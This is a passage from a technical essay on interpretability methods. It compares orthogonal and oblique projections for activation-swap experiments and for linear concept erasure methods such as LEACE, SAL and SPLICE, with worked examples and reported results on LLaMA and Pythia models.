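Let δ = h_s − h_b. An orthogonal swap moves the base by Pδ, and the remaining difference from the source is (I − P)δ. These two vectors are perpendicular, so the patched activation lies on the sphere whose diameter is the line segment from base to source. In the example this is a circle of radius 1, and the target is 1.73 from its centre, so no orthogonal swap can reach it.

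Let δ_t be the part of δ caused by the target variable and δ_o the part caused by everything else. The ideal swap adds δ_t and omits δ_o. By the same argument, an orthogonal projector of any rank can do this only if δ_t and δ_o are perpendicular. Here they are 2u₁ and −2u₂, with an inner product of −2, so increasing the rank wouldn't help.

An orthogonal swap can still have a high IIA, because IIA compares outputs, not activations. If the network only checks whether x₁ exceeds 1.5, the values (2, 1) and (3, 1) lead to the same answer. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, analyse an extreme case in which a subspace affects later layers only through the signs of its coordinates. A swap in such a subspace only needs to get the signs right.

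### Oblique projections from alignment maps

An experimenter who replaces the DAS rotation with a more general alignment map may use an oblique projection without ever writing down A and B. Grant and colleagues allow any invertible matrix W. If the diagonal matrix D selects the coordinates to replace, the swap becomes

h' = h_b + W⁻¹DW(h_s − h_b).

The projector is P = W⁻¹DW, and P² = P because D² = D. The chosen rows of W are the read directions, and the corresponding columns of W⁻¹ are the write directions. In the example, W⁻¹ has columns u₁ and u₂, and W has rows b₁ = (1, −0.577) and b₂ = (0, 1.155). Replacing the first coordinate gives the oblique swap from the table.

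The chosen rows determine the whole swap when W is a rotation, but with a general W the other rows matter too. The swap must leave the other coordinates unchanged, so its range consists of the vectors perpendicular to the rows that D leaves out. Suppose the first row of W stays b₁ but the second becomes (0.577, 1). The swap then still reads with b₁ but also writes along b₁, and it gives (3, 0) again. Publishing only the chosen rows of a general alignment map therefore specifies the read directions but not the write directions.

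The projection is orthogonal exactly when every chosen row of W is perpendicular to every unchosen row. Rows within the same group don't have to be perpendicular to each other. An invertible W usually doesn't meet this condition, so its projection is usually oblique.

### The two leakage conditions

With more variables, the activation is h = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + …, and later layers might measure variable j as r_jᵀh. Consider a rank-one swap with write direction a and read direction b, scaled so that bᵀa = 1. Let Δx_i be the source's value of variable i minus the base's. The swap changes the measurement of variable j by

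(r_jᵀa)(bᵀu₁Δx₁ + bᵀu₂Δx₂ + …).

If the first variable is the target, the second bracket should contain only Δx₁. This requires bᵀu_i = 0 for every other variable. Otherwise, the source's values for those variables also affect the change. The first bracket should be zero for every variable except the target, which requires r_jᵀa = 0. Otherwise, the swap disturbs variables that should keep their base values.

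For a subspace, the two conditions are

BᵀU_o = 0 and R_oᵀA = 0,

where the columns of U_o are the directions that represent the other variables, and the columns of R_o are the directions with which later layers measure them. Garg and colleagues reach the same kind of condition from the question of how many features a layer can store. They show that a feature's representation vector must be nearly perpendicular to the probe vectors of other features, but not to their representation vectors. Different features can even have highly correlated representation vectors and still be linearly readable.

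The orthogonal swap along u₁ violates the read condition, because u₁ᵀu₂ = 0.5. The orthogonal swap along b₁ violates the write condition if later layers use b₂ to measure the second variable, because b₂ᵀb₁ = −0.667. Different test pairs expose these errors:

| Source values | Target | Orthogonal along u₁ | Orthogonal along b₁ | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1), both variables differ | (3, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
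| (3, 1), only the first differs | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (1, −1), only the second differs | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Test pairs that differ only in the target variable can't reveal read leakage. In the MIB benchmark, the carry subspace in Llama worked on pairs that differed only in the carry and failed on random pairs. Read leakage would produce that pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that read leakage caused it.

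The write condition depends on how later layers measure the other variables. Suppose they measure the second variable along u₂ instead of b₂. The measurement is then 1.5 for the base and 2.5 for an ordinary input with values (3, 1), although the second variable is the same in both. The oblique swap reproduces that input's activation, including the interference. The orthogonal swap along b₁ keeps the measurement at 1.5, but its activation isn't the one the network would compute for values (3, 1). Writing along u₁ therefore gives a realistic counterfactual, while writing perpendicular to a particular downstream measurement direction holds that measurement fixed. One write can do both only if the network's own measurements don't interfere.

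Later layers may also not respond to some directions at all. Grant and colleagues note that adding a vector from the null space of the next weight matrix leaves that matrix's output unchanged. Several write directions can therefore give different patched activations but the same output from that matrix.

### Finding the read directions

Once the directions of the other variables are known, the read directions can be calculated with linear algebra. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) define an oblique projector by three properties: its outputs lie in the target subspace, it leaves vectors in that subspace unchanged, and it sends vectors in a reference subspace to zero. They credit Behrens and Scharf with introducing such projectors in signal processing, to separate a signal from interference that isn't perpendicular to it. They use the projector to split a network's predictions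 into contributions from its input features, but the same formula applies to activations.

Let E be the orthogonal projector that removes the span of the other variables, E = I − U_o(U_oᵀU_o)⁻¹U_oᵀ. Taking B = EA gives read directions that satisfy the first leakage condition:

P = A(AᵀEA)⁻¹AᵀE.

In the example, removing the u₂ component from u₁ gives u₁ − 0.5u₂ = (0.75, −0.433), which is 0.75b₁. The formula then gives P = u₁b₁ᵀ.

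This solution requires a list of the other variables and prevents leakage only from those on the list. In a larger space, it ignores everything perpendicular to both A and U_o, so it still relies on the perpendicularity assumption for unlisted variables. Suppose the site has a third neuron and an unlisted third variable along (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product of that direction with the read direction (1, −0.577, 0) is 0.6, so 60% of the variable's difference leaks into the swap.

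The target direction must also be linearly independent of the other concept directions. *PaCE* (2024) uses an oblique decomposition to remove unwanted concepts from activations. Its idealised example removes "red" from an activation for "red apple" without affecting "apple". Orthogonal projection tends to change "apple" too when the two directions overlap. The decomposition needs as many concept directions as possible, but a long list of them is often linearly dependent. The components then have no unique values, and an exact projector may not exist. For example, if the other directions span the whole space, no nonzero read direction is perpendicular to all of them.

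Approximate read directions may still work if few variables are active at once. For m features with at most k active (k here counts features, not rank), Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to recover every value to a fixed accuracy. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes need more because small interference terms from several active features can add up in a probe's reading. An oblique swap also reads linearly, so the same limit applies.

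*LEACE* (2023) and *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), which presents the SPLICE method, instead compute oblique projections from data and labels.

### Amplification

An orthogonal projection never makes a vector longer, but an oblique one can. For a rank-one projector P = abᵀ with bᵀa = 1, the largest possible ratio between the length of the change and the length of the difference is ‖a‖‖b‖. In the two-variable case, a is the unit vector u₁ and b must be perpendicular to u₂. If the variables' directions are an angle θ apart, the angle between a and b is 90° − θ. The condition bᵀa = 1 then gives ‖b‖ = 1/sin θ, so

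largest amplification = 1/sin θ.

When there are several other variables, θ is the angle between the target direction and the subspace that the others span. For a projector of higher rank, θ is the smallest angle between a vector in the range and a vector in the kernel.

| Angle between the directions | Share of the other variable's difference that an orthogonal swap reads | Largest amplification by the oblique swap |
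|---|---|---|
| 85° | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 2.0 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 5.8 |

Both methods have problems when the angle between u₁ and u₂ is small. If the angle is only 10° and the values are the same as before, the base and source activations have lengths of about 2 but differ by a vector of length only 0.35, because the changes in the two variables nearly cancel. The orthogonal swap along u₁ adds only 0.03 to the first variable, when it should add 2. The oblique swap adds the correct amount but doubles the activation's length to about 4. Even a correct counterfactual may therefore be far from any activation the network normally produces, if the network rarely combines those values.

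The oblique projector also amplifies errors. Noise of size 0.1 along b₁ changes the patched activation by 0.58 at an angle of 10°. An error in the other variable's direction causes leakage as well. If the true angle is θ and the experimenter uses an angle θ̂ in the same plane, the share of the second variable that leaks in is

|sin(θ̂ − θ)| / sin θ̂.

Using 90° for θ̂ gives a leakage of |cos θ|, the same as the orthogonal swap. In this setting, an orthogonal projection is the same as an oblique one that assumes the directions are perpendicular. Estimating the angle reduces leakage only if the estimate is better than 90°. An estimate of 65° reduces leakage from 0.50 to 0.10 when the true angle is 60°, but an estimate of 75° increases it from 0.09 to 0.18 when the true angle is 85°.

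### Perpendicularity depends on the inner product

The distinction between orthogonal and oblique projections assumes a particular way to measure angles. An inner product assigns a number to each pair of vectors, and two vectors are perpendicular if that number is zero. The usual choice is xᵀy, but xᵀMy is also an inner product for any symmetric, positive definite matrix M. The orthogonal projection onto the span of A under this product is

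P = A(AᵀMA)⁻¹AᵀM,

which is the oblique formula with B = MA. Conversely, every projector W⁻¹DW is orthogonal under the inner product with M = WᵀW. In the example, M has rows (1, −0.577) and (−0.577, 1.667). This makes u₁ and u₂ perpendicular, and Mu₁ = b₁. Choosing an inner product is therefore another way to choose the read directions for a given range.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why read and write directions are different kinds of object. Suppose an invertible matrix C changes the coordinates of every activation h to Ch. A write direction a must then become Ca, while a read direction b must become C⁻ᵀb (the inverse transpose of C times b) to give the same measurement. Code stores both as lists of d numbers, but treating one kind as the other requires an inner product. If both directions transform correctly, the projector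 P becomes CPC⁻¹ and the swap is the same operation in new coordinates. Recomputing an orthogonal projection after the change generally gives a different swap.

In some parts of a transformer, such coordinate changes don't affect its outputs. An attention head computes an attention score from the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves all scores unchanged. But it turns the perpendicular keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose inner product is −0.75. An orthogonal swap in key space can therefore have different effects in two networks that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues show that rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions, reduce this freedom but don't remove it. These changes don't affect the residual stream, so the argument doesn't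 rule out using the usual inner product there.

### The causal inner product

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows the same freedom at the output of a language model. The final activation λ gives each word y a score λᵀγ(y), where γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix, and every final activation by the inverse transpose, leaves every score unchanged. The training objective depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it doesn't determine an inner product.

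They proposed choosing one based on meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely and independently, like language (English or French) and gender ("king" or "queen"). A causal inner product makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. To estimate one, Park and colleagues assumed that for a random word in the vocabulary, the value of one concept says little about the value of another. This assumption still leaves d free numbers, and they made the simplest choice. The write direction for a concept is then

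a = Cov(γ)⁻¹b,

where b is the average difference between the unembedding vectors of paired words, such as "king" and "queen", and Cov(γ) is the covariance of all the unembedding vectors. For example, suppose these vectors have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. If the read direction is (1, 1), the write direction is (0.25, 1). A separable concept with read direction (4, −1) gives zero along this write direction. Writing along (1, 1) instead would change its measurement by 3.

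Park and colleagues also proved that a direction that changes only the intended concept must have zero dot product with the read direction of every concept causally separable from it. This is the write condition for the final layer, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "causal selectivity".

Park and colleagues experimented on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, using 27 concepts such as verb forms, gender and pairs of languages. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. Adding the write direction for gender made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but hardly changed the preference for "King" over "king". With a large enough addition, "queen" became the most likely continuation of "Long live the". These interventions added a chosen amount of a direction rather than copying a value from a source. Park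 and colleagues intervened at the final layer and left intermediate layers, where most swaps take place, to future work.

Later tests cast doubt on whether this inner product captures something special about meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) report that the perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical inner product of about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Yao and colleagues, summarising this criticism, add that whitening can also produce near-perpendicularity. The heatmap of concept pairs is therefore weaker evidence than the interventions on "king" and "queen".

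In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested the covariance matrix more directly. They translated concept directions between languages by finding the best rotation from one space to the other, with and without whitening by the unembedding covariance. As a control, they kept the covariance's eigenvalues but replaced its eigenvectors with random ones. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real matrix beat the plain rotation in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the randomized matrix beat it in 51.0%. The real eigenvectors gave no measurable benefit (p = 0.95). This experiment tests how well concept directions transfer between languages, so it doesn't show that the write directions fail in an intervention.

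Another result from Acharya and colleagues supports treating read and write directions separately. In the four models they checked, differences between unembedding vectors, which are read directions at the output, lay mostly along high-variance directions of the covariance. Differences between mean activations leaned towards low-variance directions in all 17 models, and did so more than matched random directions in 13. Multiplying a read direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ shifts it in the same general way, because the inverse shrinks high-variance components most. However, linear probes also leaned towards low-variance directions, so the contrast doesn't apply to every kind of read direction.

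### The case for each projection

Orthogonal projection is the better default when little is known about the other variables. It needs only one subspace, and the patched activation is never farther from the base than the source is. Muratore and Mathis use an orthonormal projector for the related reason that it lets them compare the size of an edit with the displacements that swaps naturally produce. But the bound on distance doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. For example, Grant and colleagues consider a class whose activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point on the edge with the second coordinate of another can give a point 1.41r from the centre, outside the class.

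High dimensionality also reduces leakage, but small overlaps can add up. Random unit vectors in the 768 dimensions of BERT-base typically have an inner product of about 0.036 in magnitude, so a single overlap hardly matters. But if 100 other variables differ between base and source by as much as the target does, with random signs, their combined leakage is typically about 0.36 times the target's own change. Using pairs that differ in fewer variables reduces this leakage, but also makes the test less informative about it.

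Another option is to make the features more nearly perpendicular. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) compared models with and without a penalty on overlap between features. At one intervention strength, accuracy at replacing one animal concept with another was 72.5% with the strictest penalty and 62.8% with no penalty. The results for locations were harder to interpret, because the model's answers often didn't mention the inserted location. This approach changes the features, so it doesn't solve the problem for a network whose variables already overlap.

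An oblique projection is worth the extra work when the interfering variables are few, their directions are well estimated, and they overlap substantially with the target. When the target and interfering directions are 60° apart, a correct read direction removes a leakage of one half and amplifies differences by at most 15%. At 10°, the same correction may amplify noise nearly sixfold, and at 85° there is little leakage to remove. If an oblique projection is trained only to produce the right outputs, its separate read and write directions also give training more freedom to connect parts of the activation that the network itself doesn't connect.

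## Estimating an oblique projection from data

The previous section's formula for read directions requires a full list of the other variables at the site, which experimenters rarely have. Covariances between activations can partly replace this list. Researchers have studied this approach most closely in linear concept erasure, which edits activations so that no linear classifier can predict a chosen concept, such as a person's gender. Erasure and swapping can use the same projector, but it may work for only one of them.

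### What erasure fixes and what it leaves free

Let x be an activation (h in the swap formula) and let z be its label, a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. An erasing map replaces x with Tx + c, where T is a matrix and c is a constant vector. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the mapped activations if and only if every class has the same mean after the map. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing every activation with its class mean can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss. When the means are equal, this replacement makes all activations the same vector, so the classifier does no better than a constant guess.

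Equal class means are equivalent to zero covariance between activations and labels. If Σxz is the matrix of covariances between the entries of x and those of z, erasure changes it to TΣxz. The condition is therefore

TΣxz = 0.

This requires the kernel of T to contain the columns of Σxz, which span the differences between class means. It does not constrain the range of T.

To compare this with a swap, we can write T = I − E, where E is the projector onto the part that the eraser removes. The kernel of T is the range of E, and the range of T is the kernel of E. Erasure thus requires certain write directions in E but does not determine its read directions. An earlier method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), makes E an orthogonal projector, so its read and write directions are the same. SAL meets the condition if it removes the whole span of Σxz. LEACE removes the same span but chooses the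 read directions that change the activations least.

### Why the smallest edit is usually oblique

An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. Here the subspace isn't given, because the condition specifies what T must remove but not where the points must lie afterwards.

*LEACE* illustrates this with two neurons. The first neuron and the concept z each take the value 1 or −1 at random, independently of each other, and the second neuron stores their sum. The two class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so T has to send the second axis to zero. SAL sets the second neuron to zero. LEACE sets it to the value of the first neuron, which contains no information about z but predicts the rest of the sum.

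| Activation | z | After SAL | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods erase z completely. The mean squared change is 2 for SAL and 1 for LEACE.

In general, LEACE finds the smallest edit in three steps. It whitens the activations, which makes their entries uncorrelated with variance 1, then removes the span of the whitened covariances by an orthogonal projection, and finally undoes the whitening. If Σxx is the covariance matrix of the activations and W = Σxx^(−1/2), the removed part is

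E = W⁻¹P_W W,

where P_W is the orthogonal projector onto the span of WΣxz. LEACE subtracts E(x − μ) from x, where μ is the mean activation.

In the example, whitening takes (1, 2) to about (0.45, 1.34). Projecting out the direction (−0.45, 0.89) leaves (0.89, 0.45), and undoing the whitening gives (1, 1), as in the table.

Whitening helps because it removes correlations between directions, so the remaining directions can't linearly predict the discarded ones. Without it, an orthogonal projection may discard something that the remaining directions could have restored, like the value of the first neuron inside the sum. The proof treats each entry of the activation as a separate regression problem and finds its best approximation among linear combinations uncorrelated with z. The same solution therefore minimises the mean squared edit under every inner product.

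### The removed part as read and write directions

The following derivation puts E into the form A(BᵀA)⁻¹Bᵀ. It assumes that Σxx is invertible and that Σxz has independent columns. With one-hot labels the columns of Σxz sum to zero, so one of them has to go, and K classes give a rank of at most K − 1. The orthogonal projector in whitened coordinates is

P_W = WΣxz(ΣxzᵀW²Σxz)⁻¹ΣxzᵀW.

Since W² = Σxx⁻¹, multiplying by W⁻¹ on the left and W on the right gives

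E = Σxz(ΣxzᵀΣxx⁻¹Σxz)⁻¹ΣxzᵀΣxx⁻¹.

LEACE's write directions are A = Σxz and its read directions are B = Σxx⁻¹Σxz. For two classes, Σxz is a multiple of the difference of class means, and the multiple cancels in E. The read direction is then Σxx⁻¹ times that difference, which is the direction linear discriminant analysis uses to separate two classes. SAL, by contrast, both reads and writes along mean differences.

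LEACE can also be described as two regressions. The first gives the best linear prediction of the centred label from the activation, ΣxzᵀΣxx⁻¹(x − μ). The second regresses the activation on this prediction and gives E(x − μ), the part of the activation that LEACE removes. A variant, Oracle LEACE, uses the true label instead of a prediction and makes a still smaller edit, but it needs a label for every input.

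### From erasing to swapping

The same E works in the swap formula, h' = h_b + E(h_s − h_b). In the two-neuron example, E reads the second neuron minus the first, which equals z, and writes to the second neuron. If the base is (1, 2) and the source is (−1, −2), z is 1 in the base and −1 in the source, so the swap lowers the second neuron by 2 and gives (1, 0). An ordinary input with the base's first neuron and the source's z would have this same activation. An orthogonal swap along the second neuron gives (1, −2), which implies z = −3, a value that never occurs.

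E can also recover the ideal oblique swap from the previous section, where two variables lay along unit vectors u₁ and u₂ at 60°. If the variables are uncorrelated in the data and each has variance 1, then Σxz = u₁ and Σxx⁻¹u₁ = b₁, the direction perpendicular to u₂, so E = u₁b₁ᵀ. This doesn't require labelling the second variable or finding its direction, because the covariance matrix Σxx already includes that variable's effect.

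This works only if the second variable varies in the data. If the experimenter estimates E from pairs that differ only in the target, u₂ contributes nothing to the covariance matrix. With a pseudoinverse in place of Σxx⁻¹, the read direction then becomes u₁, as in an orthogonal swap. Minimal pairs are convenient for finding write directions, but estimating read directions requires more varied inputs.

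Correlated variables cause a different problem. If the two variables have correlation 0.5, the difference of class means also contains some of the second variable, and Σxz becomes u₁ + 0.5u₂. The read direction is still b₁. For base values (1, 1) and source values (3, −1), the swap correctly raises the first variable by 2 but also raises the second by 1, giving (3, 2) instead of (3, 1).

An eraser should move both variables, because a classifier could otherwise use the second to guess the first. A swap should change only the first, because the hypothesised algorithm keeps the second at its base value however strongly the two correlate in the data. To estimate the write direction for a swap, the experimenter can balance the dataset so that the variables are uncorrelated. If both variables are labelled, regressing the activations on both at once also recovers u₁ as that direction.

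Erasing a component by subtracting E(x − μ) is the same as swapping in that component of the mean activation. In the two-neuron example this turns (1, 2) into (1, 1), which no input produces, because z is never zero. Erasure tests whether the network's behaviour depends on the removed component. Swapping in the component from another input is more informative about what the component represents, because it tests for a particular predicted answer. E is estimated without the network's outputs, so a swap with it still needs an IIA test on new pairs.

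### Estimating the covariance matrix

The read directions depend on the inverse of Σxx, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σxx has about 8.4 million distinct numbers. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear predictor can usually fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. E then appears to read the concept exactly on the training activations but may read mostly noise on new ones. *LEACE* used about 4.2 million tokens to estimate the matrices for its language-model experiments.

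Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) meet the same difficulty in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, where they compare a medical model's embedding with features chosen by experts. They add a multiple of the identity, λI, to each covariance matrix before whitening, and estimate λ from the data. If we do the same in E, E remains a projector with the same range for every λ. A small λ gives nearly the LEACE read directions, and a very large λ gives those of SAL.

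In the 60° example with uncorrelated variables, the share of the second variable that leaks into the swap is 0.5λ / (0.75 + λ):

| λ | Leakage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.29 |
| Very large | 0.50 |

Random noise of variance λ in every neuron has the same effect on the covariance matrix, so even a perfect estimate of Σxx can leave some leakage. Reading with b₁ would avoid this leakage but would also pick up more of the noise.

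Tello Ayala and colleagues also remove fewer directions than LEACE does. After whitening, they remove only those whose correlation with the expert features reaches a threshold. They do this because the expert features may contain a weak, noisy version of something the embedding represents much better, in which case erasing every linear association would discard useful information. In a constructed example, two such factors had correlations of 0.3 with their expert counterparts. Exact erasure removed both, while a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 kept them.

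### LEACE and SAL inside language models

The strongest evidence that the read directions matter comes from experiments on models with fixed weights. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) from the input to every transformer block, fitting each layer's erasure after editing the layers before it. It then measured how well the model still predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. As a control, it erased random subspaces of the same rank.

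| Model | No erasure | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

An experimenter who used only SAL would have attributed a much larger effect to part of speech. But SAL also lacked the constant term that keeps the mean activation in place, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between orthogonal and oblique projections. (This term cancels in a swap.) Even with LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than predicting tokens from their frequencies alone, which scores 2.66.

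LEACE also showed that an oblique projection can amplify activations. At some layers of some models, the activations grew until the network produced invalid numbers, which never happened with SAL. To prevent this, the researchers mixed the two erasers, αT_LEACE + (1 − α)T_SAL, choosing α so that the total variance did not increase. Because the two erasers have the same kernel, the mixture is still a projector and still erases the concept. A swap could mix the two versions of E in the same way, but this would cause some leakage.

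### Preserving a second label with SPLICE

LEACE keeps the edit small but doesn't distinguish useful information from the rest. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* presents SPLICE (later papers write SPLINCE), which also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label y. Its two constraints are

TΣxz = 0 and TΣxy = Σxy.

The added constraint places the columns of Σxy in the range of T, and SPLICE makes the smallest edit that satisfies all the constraints. A solution requires the whitened spans of Σxz and Σxy to share only the zero vector. SPLICE coincides with LEACE if these whitened spans are perpendicular, but perpendicularity in the original coordinates isn't enough.

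We can compare the three methods on the two variables at 60°, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The eraser has to remove x₁, the task label is x₂, and a later layer measures x₂ with the correct read direction. This example isn't from the paper.

| Erasure | What the later layer measures | Covariance of that measurement with x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | x₂ | 1 |
| SAL | 0.71x₂ − 0.36x₁ | 0.54 |
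| LEACE | x₂ − 0.5x₁ | 0.75 |
| SPLICE | 1.33x₂ − 0.67x₁ | 1 |

Any eraser must subtract something that depends on x₁, which lowers the covariance with x₂. SPLICE restores the covariance by increasing the weight on x₂ by a third, which alters the later layer's response to a change in x₂ alone. In this example, LEACE preserves that response but lowers the covariance.

This makes SPLICE's removed part a poor choice for a swap between correlated variables. With the base (1, 1) and the source (3, −1), the target is (3, 1). SPLICE gives (5, 3), which is further from the target than LEACE's (3, 2).

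### Equal kernels and retrained classifiers

All three measurements in the table are multiples of x₂ − 0.5x₁, so a classifier trained after the erasure could make the same predictions in each case by changing its weight on the measurement. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves more generally that if two erasing projections have the same kernel, a linear classifier retrained on either output gives identical predictions, provided the loss has a unique minimiser and training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

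For the proof, let T₁ and T₂ be the two projections. If T₁ gives two activations the same output, their difference lies in the shared kernel, so T₂ also gives them the same output. So T₁x determines T₂x and vice versa, and an invertible linear map F takes T₁x to T₂x. A classifier with weights θ on T₁x makes the same predictions as one with weights F⁻ᵀθ on T₂x, so training can reach the same predictions from either projection.

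Regularisation breaks the equivalence because θ and F⁻ᵀθ can have different lengths and so incur different penalties. Freezing the model also breaks it because the weights can't change, so predictions agree under both projections only if θᵀ(T₁ − T₂)x = 0 for every activation x. In a swap, equal kernels mean equal write directions but possibly different read directions. Since a swap always acts on a frozen network, the theorem does not justify ignoring the choice of read directions.

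A test on biographies from 28 professions shows the contrast. After the erasure of gender from BERT's last layer, accuracy at predicting the profession was as follows:

| Erasure | Classifier left unchanged | Classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.31% | 81.55% |
| SAL | 78.35% | 81.47% |
| LEACE | 81.07% | 81.62% |
| SPLICE | 81.11% | 81.64% |

The retraining used regularisation, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the differences between methods were still within the noise. The differences were larger when the researchers reduced the task to distinguishing professors from everyone else and made profession and gender strongly correlated. When the two labels matched 90% of the time, LEACE kept only 7% of the squared length of Σxy and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLICE then gave the best accuracy under regularised retraining, but its advantage disappeared when the penalty was very small,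 as the theorem predicts.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) reports a similar result for worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and concept. LEACE and SPLINCE had the same average worst-group accuracy on three of four datasets and differed by about half a point on the fourth (59.47% and 58.98%). Reducing the overlap between task and concept before erasure had a much larger effect, raising LEACE's worst-group accuracy from 13.71% to 74.45% on a bird-classification dataset.

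### Preservation or overshoot in Llama

Language models are a better guide to what happens in a swap, because nobody retrains them after the edit. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* tried to erase gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual information about gender. It used unfinished sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. "Plumber" has a high stereotype score because people associate the job with men, and "waiter" has a high factual score because the word itself refers to a man.

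The researchers estimated how strongly each score predicted the log odds of "he" against "she". They report exponentiated coefficients, which give the factor by which the odds change when a score rises by one unit, so a value of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Coefficient | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
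| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

For Llama 2 7B, every method reduced the stereotype coefficient to about 0.8, slightly past the neutral value of 1. SPLICE also raised the factual coefficient from 15.71 to 24.27, so the edited model responds to factual gender more strongly than the original did. A designer who wants the model to rely more on facts may welcome this, but it is a side effect if the edit was meant to change only the model's response to stereotypes.

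The regression is linear in the log-odds, so it is fairer to compare effect sizes on a log scale. On that scale, the factual effect in Llama 2 7B is 64% of the original after SAL, 91% after LEACE and 116% after SPLICE. LEACE is closest to the original in both Llama 2 models. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE is closest, at 88%, compared with 69% for LEACE. The reported significance tests compare SPLICE with LEACE, not with the original model, so they don't show whether SPLICE preserves the effect.

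The overshoot may occur because SPLICE keeps the covariance constant by increasing the weight on the variable it preserves, as it did in the worked example. The researchers selected test prompts on which the two scores were uncorrelated, so a regression would measure the increased weight directly. The example also reproduces the order of SAL, LEACE and SPLICE and the slight reversal of the erased variable's effect. Llama's last layer contains far more than two variables, so the match is only suggestive.

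The effect is visible in an experiment that used SPLICE to erase smiling from the raw pixels of photographs while preserving whether the person wore glasses. The two labels matched 90% of the time in the sample. SPLICE exaggerated the feature it was meant to preserve, tending to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

Most swaps take place in earlier layers, where SPLICE is less reliable. The researchers caution that it prioritizes preserving Σxy over keeping the edit small, which can distort the activations, and that it sometimes fails in middle layers. When they edited several of the final layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual coefficient was 37.94 for the last three layers, 15.09 for the last five and 78.17 for the last nine. On a task that requires identifying which of two people a pronoun refers to, accuracy fell as they edited more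 layers. They suggest that the 40 professions in the task label may have imposed too many constraints. In a middle layer, the directions worth preserving are those that later layers use, and covariance with a final task label may not identify them. The researchers leave a version of SPLICE based on those directions to future work.

### Why nonlinear erasure keeps orthogonal projections

All the methods so far depend on class means, so they miss variables that a network encodes in other ways. If a neuron is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 with equal probability for the other, both class means and Σxz are zero. A nonlinear classifier can still separate the classes perfectly, but these methods find no direction for E to read or write.

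Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the entire distributions of the classes match, not just their means. They still require the projection to be orthogonal because they think an eraser for unknown later tasks should preserve the local geometry of the embeddings, meaning the distances between them. One version of their method starts with an orthogonalised LEACE projection, which equalises the means, and then learns a further orthogonal projection inside the remaining subspace.

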